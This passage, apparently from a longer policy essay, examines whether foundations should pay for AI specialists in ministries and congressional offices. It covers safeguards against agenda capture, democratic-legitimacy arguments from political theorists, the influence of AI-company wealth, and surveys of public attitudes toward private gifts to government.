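| Screening | Removes donors with clear conflicts | Must cover the sponsor's own donors | Must cover every contributor | Must cover the provider | Works only if the charity screens too |
| Disclosure | Shows the amount and purpose | Must name who funds the sponsor | Must give each donor's amount | Must put a value on the help | Fails if the charity hides its donors |
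| Recusal | Little help with topics | Covers private interests, not beliefs | Covers the people who choose projects | Covers advice that would profit the adviser | Little help with topics |
| Money without conditions | Strong protection | Strong if the host assigns the work | Partial, since the subject is usually fixed | Strong if the host picks the problem | Strong if the charity adds no conditions |
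| Public money instead | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The last two safeguards are the most effective against agenda capture but the hardest to obtain, because one requires donors to give up control and the other requires taxpayers to pay. Screening, disclosure and recusal are easier to adopt and still worthwhile, because a donor who wants a particular policy may also have a financial motive.

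### Three specialists for two years

A hypothetical ministry has 12 people in its AI office and wants to spend 10% of their time studying whether AI could help someone build biological weapons. A foundation offers to pay for three more specialists for two years, at $200,000 a year each, provided they all work on that subject.

With 15 people, the office would want 1.5 of them working on biological weapons. The offer would give it at least three, even if every existing employee stopped working on the subject. If existing employees kept their current assignments, 4.2 people, or 28% of the office, would work on it. Yet the gift might not break any rule on outside pay, and a fully disclosed donor with no commercial interests would pass any screening.

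Before negotiating, the ministry should publish a dated list of the three posts it would create if the money came without conditions, so that outsiders can later compare the plan with what happened. The agreement should promise three AI specialists and allow the ministry to assign and reassign them to anything within its mandate. Such wording protects the agenda better than a general statement that the ministry remains independent.

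The foundation should pay the ministry, which would advertise the jobs, choose the people and employ them on its normal pay scale. If the foundation ran the recruitment, it could fill all three posts with people who shared its priorities, and the ministry's freedom to reassign them would matter much less. The interview panel should include at least one person whose work does not depend on the donor. In a small field, the ministry may have to look abroad or in a neighbouring discipline to find someone.

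If the foundation pays one year at a time, it can still withhold $600,000 halfway through the grant, and a cautious manager may avoid subjects it dislikes. The foundation should therefore pay the full $1.2 million at the start and be able to reclaim it only for fraud or unfilled posts. It should receive audited accounts, but for how much staff time went to each subject, it should get the same published ministry report as everyone else.

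The ministry should publish the agreement and the original source of the money, even if it came through an intermediary. The specialists should stay out of decisions that affect the foundation's grantees or companies its endowment invests in. The ministry should also decide at the outset which posts it will pay for in the third year. Otherwise it may come to rely on the three specialists and have to negotiate a renewal on the donor's terms.

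If the foundation refused all this and insisted on biological weapons, the ministry could accept one specialist and decline the other two. In an office of 13, the ministry would want 1.3 people on the subject, so it could count the new specialist towards that total and move most of its existing effort elsewhere. A second specialist would bring the office to 14 people, with two on biological weapons when the ministry would want only 1.4, and the foundation's condition would start to change the agenda.

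## Is it legitimate? The democratic arguments

Even if the ministry got every safeguard it asked for, people could still object that an unelected foundation would be paying for a fifth of its AI office. How serious this objection is depends on what makes a government's decisions legitimate. A procedural standard requires that the right people made the decision and that citizens can remove them, while a results standard requires that the decision left the public better off.

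A gift can have good results and still bypass democratic control. In 2016 the Texas billionaires John and Laura Arnold gave $360,000 so that Baltimore's police could test a plane that filmed the city for up to ten hours a day. Lemos and Charles explain in *Patriotic Philanthropy?* that spending taxpayers' money on the plane would have required approval from the city's five-member Board of Estimates. Private money did not, and the flights stayed secret until a magazine exposed them. The plane may have helped to solve crimes, but the board never had a chance to refuse it.

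Lemos and Charles also describe the schools that the Rosenwald Fund and other northern philanthropies built for Black children in the South in the early twentieth century. Most southern states had taken the vote away from Black citizens, and school money went to white children. The donors paid to build and open the schools within the state system, and the states eventually took over their upkeep. These donors also went around normal politics, but the procedural objection is much weaker when the procedure is unjust, and this one excluded the families the schools served.

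### Power that voters can't remove

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that American foundations have power without accountability. In a Stanford Social Innovation Review essay based on the book, he points out that a company can lose its customers and a politician can lose an election, but a foundation has neither customers nor voters. Its grantees hope for another grant, so they have little reason to criticise it. The law also lets founders and their families control a foundation indefinitely.

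Reich also objects that taxpayers subsidise this power. Under the 2017 tax rules, a $1,000 gift to a food bank cost a donor on a median income $850 after the deduction, and a donor in the top bracket $610. If a donor in that bracket gave $200,000 for an AI specialist's salary, the Treasury would forgo $78,000. Other taxpayers would in effect cover 39% of the salary, with no say in what the specialist worked on.

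Reich would replace the deduction with a capped tax credit at the same rate for everyone. This would be fairer, but he accepts that the very rich would have outsized power even without any tax break. The change also wouldn't affect donors who work through ordinary companies, as Schmidt Futures did. One reply to Reich, Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, notes that rich individuals don't have to disclose what they do and aren't bound by the limits on direct lobbying that apply to foundations. Tighter rules for foundations alone could therefore push money into channels that are harder for outsiders to see.

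In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist at Ohio State University, asks how philanthropy affects relationships between people who are supposed to be political equals. Her argument does not depend on tax. She told the Prindle Institute for Ethics (*Emma Saunders-Hastings*, 2022) that even a gift that helps people can do harm by taking control of shared decisions away from citizens or by leading recipients to defer to the donor's view of what is good for them.

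Saunders-Hastings's example of lost control is an offer the Gates Foundation made to states applying for federal education grants. It would fund their applications if they could show that their plans matched its priorities for school reform. A rich donor's preferences helped decide public policy, even though nobody took a bribe and the officials presumably wanted more money for schools. She adds that one large donor can impose conditions and check that they are met in a way that thousands of small donors rarely can.

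The charge of paternalism is harder to apply to AI offices. Saunders-Hastings defines paternalism as an attempt to influence people for their own good, in the belief that they are less able to choose for themselves. She does not think every restriction is paternalistic, since a donor may send vaccines because cash would not buy them locally. Likewise, a foundation may pay only for biosecurity specialists because it funds only biosecurity. It would be acting paternalistically if it refused to give unconditional money because it did not trust officials to choose well. The loss of control is a problem in both cases, so it is the stronger objection.

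### Decisions that belong to citizens

Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University in Spain, argues that the legitimacy of a gift depends largely on what it funds. In *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2021), he welcomes private money for things citizens reasonably disagree about, such as art and religion, and for groups that criticise the government. He objects when donors take over matters of basic justice. According to a review by Saunders-Hastings in *Critical Dialogue*, his principle is that "major social outcomes must issue from collectively authorized decisions", even when a private provider performs well.

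Lechterman's *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it* (2022) lists police protection, basic education and poverty relief among the goods that the public should control. Protection from an AI-assisted attack seems to belong in the same category as police protection. A foundation could fund university research on such attacks without much difficulty, but it would be up to citizens and their representatives to decide which dangers the state guards against.

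Lechterman does not want to ban private help with essential services, because he thinks a ban could be worse than the problem. He would accept such support in an emergency if it is temporary and helps the government to do the job itself. This test is useful because outsiders can check it. Some cities passed it when they took over the salaries of their resilience officers. The Bloomberg-funded programme for state lawyers does worse, since it began with a two-year commitment and was still recruiting seven years later.

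Saunders-Hastings doubts that this division of labour suits democracies that work badly. If powerful economic interests already dominate a legislature, keeping donors out may do little to give citizens more control. Lechterman replies that donors who stand in for a government take on some of its duties, such as giving the people they affect a real say. He also challenges her own view by suggesting that if voters keep electing politicians who leave a large role to philanthropy, perhaps they have approved it.

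A defender of AI fellowships could use the same argument, because the House's ethics rules allow educational fellowships and legislators can withdraw their permission, as many states did with private election grants. Saunders-Hastings replies that approval from those in charge does not settle the objections of the people a gift affects. Her reply is persuasive for schools, where parents notice what a donor has changed. It is less persuasive for AI fellows, because the people who lose out are those whose problems the office never got to, and they are unlikely to know they lost anything.

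### The case for private experiments

Reich also offers the best-known democratic defence of foundations, which he calls the discovery argument. Politicians need results before the next election and companies need profits, so both avoid experiments that may fail or take decades. A foundation can run them because it doesn't depend on voters or customers. Reich argues that it should try an idea, have it tested rigorously and, if it works, offer it to the government to adopt. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he describes such projects as auditioning for public funding.

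His main example is Andrew Carnegie, whose money helped create more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917. Citizens valued them enough to make towns take on the full cost after the programme ended. But Carnegie usually required each town to contribute an amount equal to 10% of the grant every year, so after ten years a town had put in as much as he had. The towns' early spending is therefore not good evidence that people liked the libraries, though the libraries' survival is.

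In some respects, AI safety looks like a case of government taking up work that philanthropy had tried first. Open Philanthropy paid to start Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019, when few governments were paying attention to advanced AI. Four years later, Britain set up a publicly funded AI safety institute. Rapid progress in AI would probably have drawn governments to the subject anyway, though perhaps with fewer experts to hire.

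Reich's argument is weaker for placed fellows. Horizon's newest programme fills posts in agencies that the White House had already told to work on AI security, which is useful but hardly a long-term experiment. Reich also wants demanding social science review of what foundations try, and AI fellowships have had very little of it. A foundation that wanted to rely on his argument could pay for fellows to be assigned to congressional offices by lottery and publish the results even if they were disappointing.

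Reich himself is unsure that foundations do much discovery. He cites "Timid Billions," a 1949 article in which the foundation leader Edwin Embree complained of a lack of social pioneering. Saunders-Hastings questions whether the rich should have this role at all. In Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, she argues that the same benefits could be achieved more democratically, and she has suggested public grants awarded by jury or by lot. Reich replies in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy* that public science and arts agencies already do something similar, and that politicians interfere with them. When he wrote, the Senate had recently voted to stop nearly all National Science Foundation support for political science. Public AI research could face the same pressure, so there is a reasonable case for some private money alongside it.

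### One senator and one specialist

Suppose a senator has nobody on staff who understands AI. A foundation offers to pay for a specialist who may work only on AI, and the senator freely accepts. The senator and the specialist write a clearly better AI bill than the office could have produced alone, and Congress passes it.

Judged by results, the public is better off than it would have been with no specialist. But if the senator could have assigned the same person to any issue, the office might have written a bill on rural hospitals that did more good, so a better AI law doesn't show that AI was the better use of the money.

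Voters elected the senator, who can send the specialist away, and Congress voted on the bill, but there is still a dispute over who decided that the office's extra time would go to AI. *Reconsidering 'Patriotic Philanthropy' in the Second Trump Administration* (Lemos and Charles, 2026) calls this the "benevolent dictator" objection, "benevolent" because the policy may be excellent. Lobbyists and campaign donors can only nudge an official, but a donor who attaches a condition to a gift can specify exactly what must happen before any money arrives.

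Lemos and Charles also doubt that officials accept gifts as freely as it seems. In 2001 the philanthropist Betty Brown Casey offered Washington, D.C., a mayor's mansion worth about $50 million, on a secluded site that she chose without consulting the city. The mayor was unenthusiastic but thought refusing would be "political malpractice." Officials spent more than two years trying to meet her wishes before she withdrew the offer and gave the land to the Salvation Army.

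A senator can turn down a fellow much more easily, because few voters would hear about the offer. The pressure to accept comes from the lack of an alternative. If the Senate employed technologists whom any office could borrow, a senator who still chose the foundation's specialist would be choosing much more freely.

| Argument | Main question about the specialist | What would make the arrangement more acceptable |
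|---|---|---|
| Saunders-Hastings on control | Did the donor's wealth decide what a public office worked on? | The senator can assign the specialist to any subject |
| Lechterman on citizens' decisions | Is a donor becoming a permanent part of lawmaking? | The Senate takes over the post after a fixed period |
| Reich on discovery | Is this an experiment from which the public can learn? | Independent researchers measure what the specialist changed |
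| Results alone | Did the public gain more than it would have from another use of the money? | Evidence that the AI bill was worth the work the office left undone |

The senator could also ask for a specialist before any donor made an offer. Lemos and Charles once thought such requests were fairly harmless because an elected official picks the project, but they have become more worried. A president who raises private money can pay for projects that Congress would not fund. A senator's request raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because it gives one office more staff than the Senate agreed to pay for.

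### Do AI funders check one another?

Pluralists defend foundations by arguing that many donors with different views will stop either the government or any single donor from dominating. In a 2013 essay that Marginal Revolution quoted in *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for*, Reich wrote that foundations can reduce "government orthodoxy" by spreading out decisions about public goods. He has since become ambivalent about this argument, because ordinary people's donations could also spread out those decisions. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Plutocrats or Pluralists?*, a review of his book, is more enthusiastic and praises institutions that can dissent from the state.

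AI policy has funders who disagree, but some give far more than others. The ten foundations in the Humanity AI coalition together promised an average of $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Good Ventures was expected to give to AI causes in 2026. Most of the money on both sides goes to non-profits and researchers, so this ratio is only a rough guide to the funders' influence on government.

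Another of Reich's reassurances does not hold for AI safety, where private funding exceeds public funding. In his reply to critics, according to Boston Review, Reich thought the Gates Foundation's $3 billion a year in grants "puny" beside the more than $600 billion that American governments spent on schools. In AI safety, the $1 billion expected from Good Ventures is more than ten times the yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded public bodies in the field.

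Companies, unions, civil rights groups and defence officials check foundations' influence, as other foundations do. They all press their views on Congress, and many of them have no interest in Coefficient Giving's priorities. This competition helps protect Congress as a whole, but it does much less for an office with one AI specialist, because the senator may rely on that person to decide which groups to believe. Donors could help by paying into a fund that places specialists with different interests in the same committee, if the committee had room for them.

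### Would companies fill the gap?

A more practical defence is that somebody will supply the expertise, and a foundation is a safer source than a company that wants to avoid regulation. Meta has already paid for fellows in the British government, and AI companies can afford far more specialists than a legislature can.

However, taking a foundation's money does not keep companies out. The Alignment Project accepted money from both, and AI companies can still lobby a senator who has a foundation-funded fellow. The best version of this defence is probably that the fellow may help the senator see through a company's claims. That works only if the fellow is independent of the companies, and it does not explain why the foundation should also choose the subject.

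A third option is for the government to hire its own specialists, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done. A congressional office that needs help this month may not be able to do this. The argument is strong for that office, but it supports a temporary arrangement while Congress pays for its own experts.

### When the money comes from AI companies

Saunders-Hastings's *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018) argues that elite influence can be undemocratic even when it is public-spirited. By that standard, a foundation funded by shares in AI companies has the same basic problem as one funded by oil or software wealth. The source of the wealth raises a separate worry about self-interest.

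In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand et al. (2020) found evidence that US companies may use philanthropy as a tool of political influence, involving large sums compared with other channels. Their VoxEU summary mentions an earlier newspaper report about defence companies that gave to lawmakers' favourite charities. The study covers companies, whose managers work for shareholders, whereas a foundation that has sold its shares has no duty to shareholders and no profit to protect.

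A foundation's current holdings therefore matter more than where its fortune began. If it still owns a large stake in an AI company, as Moskovitz's charity reportedly does in Anthropic, a law that hurts the company also shrinks the foundation's budget. The foundation might support the law anyway, which would be good evidence of sincerity. But a public office shouldn't have to guess at a donor's motives, and it could refuse the foundation's money for work on rules that affect the company until the foundation sells its stake.

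AI wealth could also weaken the pluralist defence, even if it increases the number of donors. Suppose a stock-market listing makes 20 employees of one AI company rich, and each starts a foundation. The list of donors would look far more diverse, but the new donors' wealth would depend on the same share price, and many of them would have learned about AI risk from the same colleagues. They might still disagree, as colleagues often do. An office that wanted independent funders would need to check where their money came from as well as how many there were.

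### What citizens think

In Verasight's *Americans feel positive about philanthropy* (2025), a survey of 1,000 American adults, 64% felt positive about giving by wealthy people and foundations, 5% felt negative and 31% had no opinion. The question did not mention gifts to government. Respondents to another survey were much warier of private grants to election offices.

President Trump's White House ballroom has produced more polling than any other recent gift to government, but the results are hard to interpret. Ipsos (2025) told respondents that the administration had torn down the East Wing for a ballroom that private donors were paying $300 million to build. When the pollsters repeated the survey in 2026, Good Morning America reported that 56% opposed the project and 28% supported it. Respondents may have disliked the donors, the demolition or the president. Change Research's *Voters Oppose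 Both Taxpayer and Private Funding for Trump’s White House Ballroom* found that 66% also opposed spending $400 million of public money on it, so objections to private funding can't explain all of the opposition.

Experiments can separate these reasons. Milner, Nielson and Findley (2016) told Ugandans about real development projects and randomly varied which funder they named. People supported the projects more when the named funder was a foreign donor than when it was their own government. Citizens who distrust their government may prefer an outsider's control, which would count against some theorists' assumption that people want public bodies to decide.

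In *The political consequences of corporate donations for public service provision*, McCarty and Sumner (2024) tested whether donations weaken accountability. They showed Americans a newsletter from a fictional city about a new riverside park. Some people read that companies had given more than $18 million for such parks, and others read that taxpayers had. Each newsletter also announced either a cut or a rise in property tax. They then asked respondents to imagine the park in very bad condition and say whether this would affect their vote for the city council.

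Those who had read about both corporate donors and a tax cut were less likely to say that it would. The donations made no clear difference when taxes rose. McCarty and Sumner attribute this to residents no longer seeing themselves as the people the council mainly answers to when their taxes fall. A bad park may then mean that the council followed the companies' wishes, so voting the council out might change nothing. The finding needs some caution because the analysis kept only the 490 of 966 respondents who passed an attention check. In real American cities, higher private spending on parks went with higher turnout in mayoral elections, so there was no sign that donations discouraged voting.

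The experiment gives some support to what Lemos and Charles call the "hollow state" objection. They fear that gifts hide how little a government can afford and make voters less willing to pay taxes. Leombroni and Szabo review research with mixed results. A 2018 study by Werfel found that people were less likely to support higher taxes after learning how much charities receive, while a 2014 study by Heutel found no evidence that private donations reduced government grants to charities.

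None of these surveys asked about donor-paid staff who help write laws. A researcher could describe the senator's specialist to a few thousand people, randomly varying two details: whether a foundation, an AI company or the Senate paid the salary, and whether the funder or the senator chose the specialist's subject. The answers would show which of the two matters more to citizens.
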